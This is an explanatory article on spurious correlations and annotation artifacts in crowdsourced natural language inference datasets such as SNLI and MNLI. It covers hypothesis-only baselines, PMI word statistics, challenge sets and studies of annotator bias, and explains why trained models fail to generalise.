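# Spurious correlations in crowdsourced language datasets and the failure of trained models to generalise

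## What is a crowdsourced language dataset, and how can a model pass its test without learning the task?

A crowdsourced language dataset is a collection of text examples that many paid non-experts wrote or labelled through an online platform. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, use these datasets both to train and to test models. *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation* (Suhr, Vania and colleagues, 2021) describes crowdsourcing as one of the most common ways to collect data in the field, for tasks ranging from question answering to commonsense reasoning.

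Researchers began to document a weakness of this method in detail around 2017 and 2018. A person who writes many short sentences for small payments develops habits, and some of these correlate with particular answers. A model trained on the sentences can get the answers right by picking up on these habits. It scores well on test sentences from the same workers but may fail on sentences written by other people. Much of the evidence concerns one task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

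### Training and testing on one collection

In supervised training, a developer gives a model many inputs with the right answers, called labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible. In most of this research, the language models were first trained to fill in missing words in an enormous body of general text. They then went through supervised training on examples of one task, a stage called fine-tuning.

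A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so it has to be tested on examples it has not seen. Typically, a research group collects one dataset, shuffles it, and sets a random part aside as the test set. This exposes memorisation but not reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole collection, because a random split leaves the pattern in both parts. Linzen's (2020) central criticism of standard testing, in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, is that any correlation in the training part will also hold, approximately, in the test part, so a system that has learned it can score well there.

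*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) states this point formally for fake-news detection. It distinguishes P, the mix of examples in the dataset, from Q, the mix a model will meet in use. The share of mistakes on a held-out test set estimates the model's error rate under P, but users care about its error rate under Q. That estimate is generally a good guide to the error rate under Q only if P and Q are roughly alike. A bigger dataset of the same kind makes the estimate for P more precise without improving the estimate for Q.

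### Natural language inference

An NLI example consists of a given sentence (the premise), a second sentence to judge against it (the hypothesis), and a label. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints a premise from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) with its three hypotheses. The premise is *A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog*.

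| Hypothesis | Label | Meaning of the label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is on the phone | entailment | definitely true, given the premise |
| A woman is walking her dog | neutral | might be true |
| A woman is sleeping | contradiction | definitely false, given the premise |

The labels follow everyday judgment rather than formal logic, in which one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), which describes an earlier competition on the same task, counts a hypothesis as entailed if a person with ordinary background knowledge would infer that it is most likely true. The labels in the table above likewise ignore unlikely cases, such as someone talking on the phone while asleep. The labels also assume that both sentences describe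 the same scene. *A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean* contradicts *A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean* if there was one boat, and is neutral if there were two. Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment (RTE), and many authors treat the two names as synonyms.

NLI became popular as a test of language understanding because it looked impossible to do without understanding both sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, wrote that success requires a model to "fully capture sentence meaning". That may well be true of the task, but it may not be true of a particular set of NLI examples. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, insist on distinguishing the task from the benchmark. They define a task as a skill that researchers want a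 model to show, and a benchmark as one dataset with a scoring rule, which stands in for that skill. There is no general way to prove that a benchmark represents the skill faithfully.

### Why researchers turned to crowd workers

The first NLI datasets were small and carefully made. In the mid-1990s a group of linguists wrote FraCaS, about 350 examples sorted by the kind of meaning involved, such as plurals, comparatives or verb tense. The 2007 competition had 1,600 pairs, half for development and half for testing. Three annotators judged each pair, and the organisers dropped any on which the three disagreed. SICK, from 2014, had 4,500 training pairs, but it was partly generated automatically, which introduced spurious patterns. None of these datasets was large enough to train a neural network from scratch.

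Crowd labour made labelling far cheaper. Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online market where anyone can post small tasks for small payments. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used it to buy 8,000 entailment judgments for eight dollars in about 89 hours. The majority vote of ten workers on each pair matched the expert label up to 89.7% of the time, which was close to the 91% and 96% rates at which experts had agreed with one another on parts of the same data.

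Those workers only chose between two answers for sentences that already existed. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, for which workers wrote the hypotheses themselves, one for each label, producing 570,152 pairs. Most of the later problems depend on this change, because someone who writes a sentence to fit a label can leave a trace of that label in the wording, even when the sentence is good and the label is correct.

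Researchers had good reasons to accept that risk. Ordinary text rarely contains pairs that isolate the inference of interest. Experts could write them, but Bowman and Dahl point out that experts tend to favour the phenomena they already study, which suits a diagnostic set better than a broad benchmark. Non-experts with simple guidelines cost less and do not share that bias. Bowman and Dahl also concede that the standard crowdsourcing procedure has done rather poorly at producing difficult data, and that the resulting datasets consist largely of repetitive, easy cases.

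### MultiNLI and its two test sets

SNLI's premises are all photograph captions, so its sentences are short and concrete. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) to widen the range. It has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English. A worker saw a premise and wrote three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. For the test examples and the development examples, which researchers use to check a model while building it, four more workers labelled each pair and the majority label counted. Only 387 people contributed, an average of about 1,100 pairs each.

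The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. A "matched" test set uses the same five genres, and a "mismatched" one uses the other five, including fundraising letters, face-to-face conversations and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The idea was that a model with a real command of English should cope with genres absent from its training data. No premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test portions.

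The strongest of the three early models that Williams and colleagues trained, a neural network called ESIM, scored almost the same on the matched set (72.3%) and the mismatched set (72.1%). These similar scores could reflect workers' writing habits rather than general learning, because the mismatched set changes only the source of the premises. Workers from the same pool wrote the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions, so their habits carry over. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found direct evidence for this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which predicts the label without using the premise. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, it should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 35%. It scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set,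 so the clues it used worked almost as well in the new genres.

Changing the dataset lowered ESIM's score more. The model scored 60.7% on SNLI when trained on MNLI, compared with 86.7% when trained on SNLI. Williams and colleagues suspected that the drop came from SNLI's photo-caption style, with phrases such as "a black car starts up in front of a crowd of people" that MNLI rarely contains. That could explain the lower score without any spurious correlations in the training data, but the two scores alone are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

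### Artifact, spurious correlation, shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, 10,000 for each label. Workers who had to contradict a premise often did it the quickest way, by adding *not*, so the word appears in 2,000 of the contradictions. It appears in only 200 of the neutral hypotheses and 200 of the entailed ones, so 83% of the 2,400 hypotheses with *not* are contradictions.

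A model trained on these pairs may learn the rule "if the hypothesis contains *not*, answer contradiction". A test set made from a random tenth of the data will contain about 240 hypotheses with *not*, of which about 200 are contradictions. The rule is right 83% of the time on these hypotheses, as it is in the training data, so the problem does not show up in the test score. But the rule would be right only a third of the time on sentences from writers who use *not* equally often under all three labels. It gives the wrong answer on Linzen's example, in which *the man is awake* entails *the man is not sleeping*.

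The surplus of *not* among the contradictions is an **annotation artifact**, a pattern that comes from how a dataset was collected and helps predict the label. The link between *not* and "contradiction" is a **spurious correlation** because it holds in the dataset but isn't part of the task the dataset is meant to represent. The model's rule is a **shortcut**, a decision rule that a trained model has learned and that relies on a spurious correlation. Artifacts and spurious correlations are properties of the data, so a dataset can be full of them even if a given model uses none.

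Some spurious correlations do not come from annotators. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss cows on a beach, because cows usually stand on grass. An example can also contain an artifact without being wrong. *A woman is not taking money*, for instance, may correctly contradict its premise. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, the fault lies in the distribution of the examples, so checking them one by one will not reveal it.

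Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, so whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which conditions someone tests. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut feature.

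### In-domain tests, out-of-domain tests and challenge sets

An **in-domain test set**, such as MNLI's matched set, contains examples collected in the same way as the training examples. Many different rules can produce good performance on it. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. A network could classify these pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and any of these rules would pass an in-domain test. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions.

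An **out-of-domain test set** contains examples of the same task that come from another source or were collected by another method. SNLI is out-of-domain for a model trained on MNLI. The mismatched set is also out-of-domain, but only mildly, because its texts are new while the annotators' habits are the same. A drop in performance on such a test shows that something failed to carry over, but not what, since vocabulary, sentence length and how annotators interpreted the labels may all have changed at once.

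A **challenge set** is narrower and consists of examples written so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set for NLI. It includes pairs such as *The doctors visited the lawyer* and *The lawyer visited the doctors*. The two sentences use the same words but differ in meaning, so a model that looks only for shared words will wrongly answer "entailment".

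A model's in-domain score reveals little about the rule behind it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one language model, BERT, on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors, ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

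Papers often call challenge sets "adversarial", which obscures a useful distinction. Linzen reserves that word for attacks on one trained model, where the tester searches for changes that make it fail. In a set like HANS, the correct answers are instead those any competent reader should give, whichever model is being tested. Bowman and Dahl have a more basic objection to the fashion for hard tests. If researchers keep only the examples that current models get wrong, poor scores are guaranteed, and the test may omit whole areas of the task that the models have already mastered. Bowman and Dahl mainly criticise this kind of filtering, but a similar worry applies to challenge sets. A score of zero on sentences with swapped subjects and objects proves that a model has a specific defect, but doesn't show how often anyone will encounter it.

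### Two separate harms

One harm is that when models can solve part of a test by shortcut, their scores overstate the ability the test is meant to measure. A gap between two models may mean only that one exploits the clues more fully. Bowman and Dahl report that by 2021 the best systems approached or exceeded human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a popular collection of language tests that includes MNLI, but experts could still find simple cases that the systems got wrong. Linzen adds that the comparison with humans was uneven from the start, because the models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same process that generated the test, while the human annotators had to rely on their general knowledge of English.

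The other harm is to whoever uses the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Either harm can occur without the other. A model that relies on a shortcut may work well in practice if the same correlation holds wherever people use it, just as a grass detector will find most cows, but its benchmark score is still a misleading measure of what it can do. A model with no shortcuts can still fail on unfamiliar words. The remedies also differ, because a better test set corrects the measurement but doesn't change the models already trained on the old data.

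Verma's audit shows both harms, although its corpus is not crowdsourced. The corpus pairs genuine articles from a single news agency with articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only each article's subject heading separated the two perfectly, because real and fake articles never shared a heading. After Verma removed the headings, the agency's name and the duplicate articles, a simple word-counting model still reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. On LIAR, an independent collection of short political claims, the models trained on this corpus ranked true and false statements barely better than chance.

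Some of that collapse may reflect the change from full articles to single claims. Another of Verma's experiments shows that a drop in score can mislead. F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 when the test articles came from topics absent in training, but recovered to 0.94 when Verma resampled those articles to restore the original proportion of real to fake. Most of the fall had come from the changed proportions and a badly placed cut-off between "real" and "fake", and a smaller part from a weaker ability to tell the two apart.

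## What clues to the answer did crowd workers leave in SNLI?

### How workers wrote the hypotheses

Bowman and colleagues took almost all of SNLI's premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that earlier crowd workers had written for some 30,000 photographs. Those workers had not taken the photographs, and they mostly described the scenes literally. The researchers then showed the captions, without the photographs, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each caption, a worker wrote one hypothesis per label, which made the three labels almost equally common.

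The instructions illustrated all three labels with one caption, about two dogs running through a field. The entailment example was that there were animals outdoors, the neutral example had some puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. A note explained that dogs cannot run and sit at once, so the last sentence is false rather than uncertain. Workers could also open an FAQ, which gave advice on length and complexity and ruled out using the same sentence for many captions, as a few workers had done. There was no minimum length, and hypotheses averaged about eight words, compared with fourteen for captions.

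A smaller group of workers, which the researchers eventually narrowed to about 30 trusted people, then checked about 57,000 pairs, a tenth of the corpus, including every development and test example. Four checkers labelled each pair, which gave five votes with the original writer's label, and a pair needed three matching votes to receive a final label. All five votes matched for 58.3% of the pairs, and only 2% had no majority. Agreement was lowest for neutral pairs.

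Checking pairs one at a time could not reveal workers' writing habits. For example, one worker contradicted a caption about a man inspecting a uniform by writing *The man is sleeping*, and all four checkers correctly agreed that the pair was a contradiction.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier, on SNLI's hypotheses alone. FastText ignores word order except in pairs of neighbouring words, so it has almost no access to grammar. It still labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Its accuracy on MNLI's matched set was much lower, at 53.9%. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

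More powerful classifiers have raised the SNLI score only a little. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) reached 64% on part of the corpus by counting single words and 72% with BERT. Most of the signal found so far therefore comes from individual words, but it is spread over many of them, since a word-counting classifier restricted to the ten most informative words barely beat always guessing the most common label. All these scores are lower bounds on how well the labels can be predicted from the hypotheses, because a better classifier might find more.

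### The clues for each label

The percentages in this table come from Proebsting and Poliak's sample of about 134,000 SNLI training pairs. Each is the share of a word's uses that occur in pairs with that row's label.

| Label | What the hypotheses tend to contain | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | general words, approximate numbers | *Humans* 95%, *least* (as in "at least") 92%, *activity* 83% |
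| neutral | added details, reasons and purposes | *vacation* 94%, *favorite* 88%, *tall* 85% |
| contradiction | negation, incompatible activities | *Nobody* 93%, *naked* 88%, *sleeping* 84% |

Entailed hypotheses tend to be more general than their premises. Workers seem to have replaced *dog* with *animal*, *guitar* with *instrument* and *beach* with *outdoors*. They swapped exact numbers for *some* or *at least*, and removed gender by writing *person* or *human*. For neutral hypotheses, they added plausible details that the premise left open, using adjectives, superlatives or motives. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

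Contradictions often contain a negative word, such as *nobody* or *no*, or an activity that rules out most others. *Sleeping*, for example, contradicts almost any caption in which somebody is doing something. *Cat* also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of the clues, including *animals*, *outdoors* and the purpose clause, also appear in the example in the workers' instructions.

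The length of a hypothesis also hints at its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that workers had produced many entailments simply by deleting words from the premise. They found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With balanced labels, about 96% of the hypotheses that contain only premise words are therefore entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot use this last clue, because detecting it requires comparing the hypothesis with the premise.

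### Measuring a clue with pointwise mutual information

To rank the words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

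PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

Here p(label | word) is the share of hypotheses containing the word that have the label. PMI is positive if the word makes the label more likely, negative if it makes the label less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

In the sample above, 93% of the hypotheses with *Nobody* are contradictions, compared with about a third of all hypotheses. A hypothesis with the word is therefore 2.8 times as likely to be a contradiction as a hypothesis in general, and the PMI is ln(0.93/0.33), or about 1.03. With three equally common labels, the highest possible PMI is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs under only one label.

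Rare words can reach the maximum PMI by chance. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) lists the word *opposing*, which occurred five times in its data, always in an entailed hypothesis. Its PMI is 1.10, higher than that of *Nobody*, which occurs 592 times in Proebsting and Poliak's sample. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the count of every word under every label. This adjustment lowers the PMI of *opposing* to 0.03, with 105 entailments out of 305 adjusted uses, while *Nobody* still has a PMI of 0.78, with about 651 contradictions out of 892.

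A word with a high PMI may still add little to a classifier's accuracy. *Nobody* occurs in fewer than one in 200 hypotheses, so even a perfect rule for it would correctly label very few test items. *Sleeping* has a lower unsmoothed PMI, about 0.92, but occurs three times as often. Deciding whether the link between a word and a label is too strong to be chance also takes a statistical test, because PMI has no built-in threshold for this.

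### The same test on ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues discovered the problem independently and tested ten NLI datasets. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in only two, SNLI and MNLI. In five others, people only judged pairs that a program had put together. Researchers converted the remaining three automatically from data for other language tasks. The table lists the datasets in order of size and gives the accuracy of a hypothesis-only neural network on each. The MNLI scores are for the matched development set and the others are for test sets.

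| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Approximate size | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote hypotheses | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | workers wrote hypotheses | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | people judged pairs | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | people judged pairs | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
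| SICK | people judged pairs | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | people judged pairs | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | people judged pairs | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gain over always guessing the most common label was largest on SNLI, at 35 percentage points, but Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across the ways of building a dataset. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so the network may have had too few examples to learn whatever clues they contain. MPE does seem cleaner than SNLI, since even its most label-specific words are spread more evenly across the labels. It is less clear that SICK is cleaner, because Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lai and Hockenmaier in which negation and shared words were highly predictive of its labels.

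Grammar could be a clue as well as word choice. In FN+, a program had replaced a word in each sentence with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues read 100 hypotheses that the network had classified correctly, and found that 88% of the 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that were not entailed.

On SPR, the network beat the best published result of 80.6% without using any premises. Many SPR hypotheses are about properties such as being sentient, and a reader needs no premise to accept that experts were sentient or to deny that a campaign was. Poliak and colleagues do not consider this strictly wrong, because knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) makes a similar point about newer models. All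 twelve language models tested beat chance on multiple-choice questions with the question removed, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a school science test in this way. In their written reasoning, the models often tried to infer the missing question. On the science test, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the answer was right and 9% of those where it was wrong.

A hypothesis-only score can therefore reflect both background knowledge and traces of how people wrote the data. For SNLI, background knowledge is unlikely to be the main explanation for the score. A hypothesis containing *tall* or *because* is usually neutral, yet neither word by itself makes the sentence much more or less plausible.

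### Easy and hard test items

Hypothesis-only scores describe a dataset. To find out about models that receive both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They called an item easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis, and hard if it had not. They then trained three leading models of the time on the complete training data and scored them on the two parts separately. The results on SNLI were:

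| Model | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) report in *Grounded Textual Entailment* that 3,261 of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs are hard. The best model, DIIN, was wrong on 6.6% of the easy pairs and 27.3% of the hard ones, so the hard third of the test set accounts for about two thirds of its mistakes. On MNLI's matched set, DIIN's accuracy fell from 87.6% on easy pairs to 64.1% on hard ones.

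Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis". Their observation that most of the correct answers came from easy items is weak evidence for this, because about two thirds of SNLI's test items are easy. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard items is better evidence, although it could have explanations other than shortcuts.

The hard items consist of those on which fastText's clues pointed to the wrong label and those with no useful clue. A model that gives the misleading clues even a little weight will lose accuracy, so it may score lower on the hard items than it would on text with no clues. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that filtering can create new artifacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains *no* would make the word a clue to the other two labels. *HypoNLI* (2020) separates the cases more cleanly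 by looking for word patterns that strongly predict a label. It classes an item as easy if the pattern agrees with the correct label and hard if it conflicts, but the two groups together cover only about 2,100 SNLI test pairs.

The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts. A classifier that learns what is typical will fail on unusual, ambiguous and wrongly labelled sentences. Vu and colleagues checked 527 SNLI test pairs by hand, 176 of them hard, and did not find that wrong labels were more common among the hard ones. But the hard items may be more ambiguous. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the items that were easy for classifiers from several test sets, including SNLI and MNLI. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. However,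 the classifiers used information from both sentences, so the result may not fully apply to a split based on the hypothesis.

A recent comparison also suggests that some of the gap arises because the hard items are inherently more difficult. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested models on 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI items. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT and fine-tuned for NLI, fell from 98.9% on the easy items to 83.1% on the hard ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, fell from 96.3% to 85.6%. Its largest drop, 20 points, was on neutral items, where SNLI's own checkers had agreed least. If GPT-4o had never learned SNLI's clues, its drop of nearly 11 points would be a rough estimate of how much harder the hard items are, and shortcuts would explain only about five of RoBERTa's 16 points. But GPT-4o may well have been trained on SNLI or similar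 data, so shortcuts could explain more than five points.

### Whether models that receive the premise use it

A partial-input baseline is a model trained on only part of each example. The NLI version is a hypothesis-only classifier, which has to rely on clues in the hypothesis. A model that receives both sentences may have learned something different. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives the now common interpretation that a successful baseline "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it".

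Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI twice. The full model, trained on both sentences, scored 91%, and the version trained on hypotheses alone scored 70%. To test the full model directly, they selected test pairs likely to contain clues, choosing those that either the hypothesis-only version or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct and left the hypothesis unchanged.

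In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise has her riding it through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

The full RoBERTa model gave the new correct label for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six possible label changes. The word-counting model, which also received both sentences, did so for 16% of pairs overall. RoBERTa clearly used the premise in a way that depended on more than which words were present.

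The paper's title still overstates its results. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% (21 of 50 pairs) when a neutral pair became an entailment. One would expect a shortcut to cause errors here, because the hypothesis keeps the added detail that usually meant "neutral" in training, while the new premise makes that detail true. Average accuracy over the 300 pairs was about 73%, well below the 91% on the ordinary test set, although the edited pairs may also be harder in other ways. In their discussion, Srikanth and Rudinger say more cautiously that the model overcame the artifacts in many cases but not all, and they call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

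Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a less laborious test on more datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took pairs for which a model had predicted entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with a random one and counted how often the prediction changed. For example, if the new premise is *The dog barked*, the label for a hypothesis about some men being shuffled around should become neutral. Models trained on data from the early RTE competitions changed their predictions at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new premise did not support.

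High partial-input scores did not always accompany this behaviour. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models given part of the input scored far above the baseline, yet full models changed their answers about 98% of the time or more. Part of the problem on MNLI may be that the training data contained no unrelated sentence pairs. After Elazar and colleagues added random pairs labelled neutral to one model's training data, it changed its answers 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. They caution that a model could also pass their test just by checking whether the two sentences share words.

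They left SNLI out because its captions are too alike. Two random captions often seem to describe the same person, and in a check of 50 swapped pairs, "neutral" was correct for only 70%. Ignatev and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing every SNLI premise with *Something is happening*. RoBERTa then gave the original label for 51.4% of easy items and 28.1% of hard ones, down from 98.9% and 83.1% with the original premises. The drop shows that the model was using the premise, and the gap between easy and hard items suggests that it was also using clues in the hypothesis.

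### Why a low hypothesis-only score does not clear a dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, warned against treating a dataset as sound because a partial-input baseline fails on it. They built two artificial versions of SNLI to show why. For one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot beat chance on this data, because every hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels. A model that receives the premise can label every example correctly without any inference.

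A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so in the other version they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

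Each code word goes with all three labels, so neither word reveals anything by itself, but the two together determine the answer.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the last noun of the premise added, and 88.3% with the whole premise. Adding the noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, equal to 15% of the errors made with the hypothesis alone.

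One item pairs the hypothesis *The young boy is crying* with a premise that describes a boy smiling at the camera. The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when the word *camera* was added. The training examples it represented as most similar also had crying children in the hypothesis and *camera* at the end of the premise. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact, since nobody would conclude from the word *camera* that a boy is not crying. A hypothesis is a contradiction only if it is definitely false, and the word would at most make crying less likely, because people usually smile in front of a camera.

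Detecting SNLI's overlap clue also requires both the premise and the hypothesis. Even if every hypothesis-only classifier failed on a dataset, a model could therefore still gain accuracy by treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

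## Do the clues come from the workers, the instructions or the task itself?

The clues in SNLI may come from individual workers' habits, such as a favourite way of contradicting a caption. The researchers' sample sentences may have suggested the same wording to everyone. The task itself, such as writing a sentence that must be false, may also push almost anybody towards the same few solutions.

These explanations make different predictions. If the clues are workers' personal habits, a model should do worse on text by workers whose writing was not in its training data. If workers copied the examples in the instructions, their wording should change when the examples change. If the task itself produces the clues, they should remain even with new workers and new examples.

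### The habits of individual writers

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for writers' personal habits, which they call annotator bias, in three datasets with records of who wrote each example. The datasets were MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science facts and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. A few people wrote a large part of each dataset.

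| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share from the five busiest writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (without the mismatched genres) | 402,517 | 380 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% |

They first fine-tuned BERT with and without a code that identified the worker who wrote each example. The code raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the last gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). MNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the code alone carries almost no information about the label. It can help only if workers differ in how they express a label.

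Next, they trained BERT to recognise the five busiest writers from the text alone. It recognised CommonsenseQA's writers well, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, and also the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, with a score of 0.8. Scores for MNLI's writers were below 0.5.

Finally, they tested the model on examples from writers left out of the training data and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. For five groups of occasional OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random sets. Results for similar groups were mixed on CommonsenseQA (from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher) and MNLI (from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher). The OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA figures are rough, because most of these groups had written fewer than 100 questions.

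Accuracy may also drop on a new writer's examples because that person writes harder ones. To check this, Geva and colleagues took each of the five writers with the most examples in turn and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples from the test set into the training set, removing other training examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise if the model lacked experience of the writer's habits, but change little if the examples are just hard.

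Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Some of this gain may come from familiar subject matter, since one person's questions may share topics as well as phrasing. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, and Geva and colleagues concluded that the gaps there mostly reflect how hard each person's examples are.

Writers' personal habits therefore cannot explain most of MNLI's clues. A hypothesis-only classifier beats guessing on MNLI by almost 20 points, while telling a full model who wrote each example adds 1.6 points. The comparison is indirect, because the study did not include a test of a hypothesis-only classifier on unseen writers. But if the clues differed much from person to person, models should have done worse on new writers than they did.

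Workers also differ in how much effort they make. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short passages. They recorded the workers' time and keystrokes and looked for six signs of low effort, including copying from the passage and reusing the same phrasing. Models that saw only part of the input did better on questions from workers who showed more of these signs.

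They concluded that most writers sometimes take the easy way, since 68% ranked in the top quarter on at least one sign of low effort. That figure is weak evidence, because six unrelated rankings would put about 82% of people in at least one top quarter. A more informative figure is the 14% who ranked in the top quarter on at least four signs, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Low effort therefore seems to be concentrated in a minority of writers.

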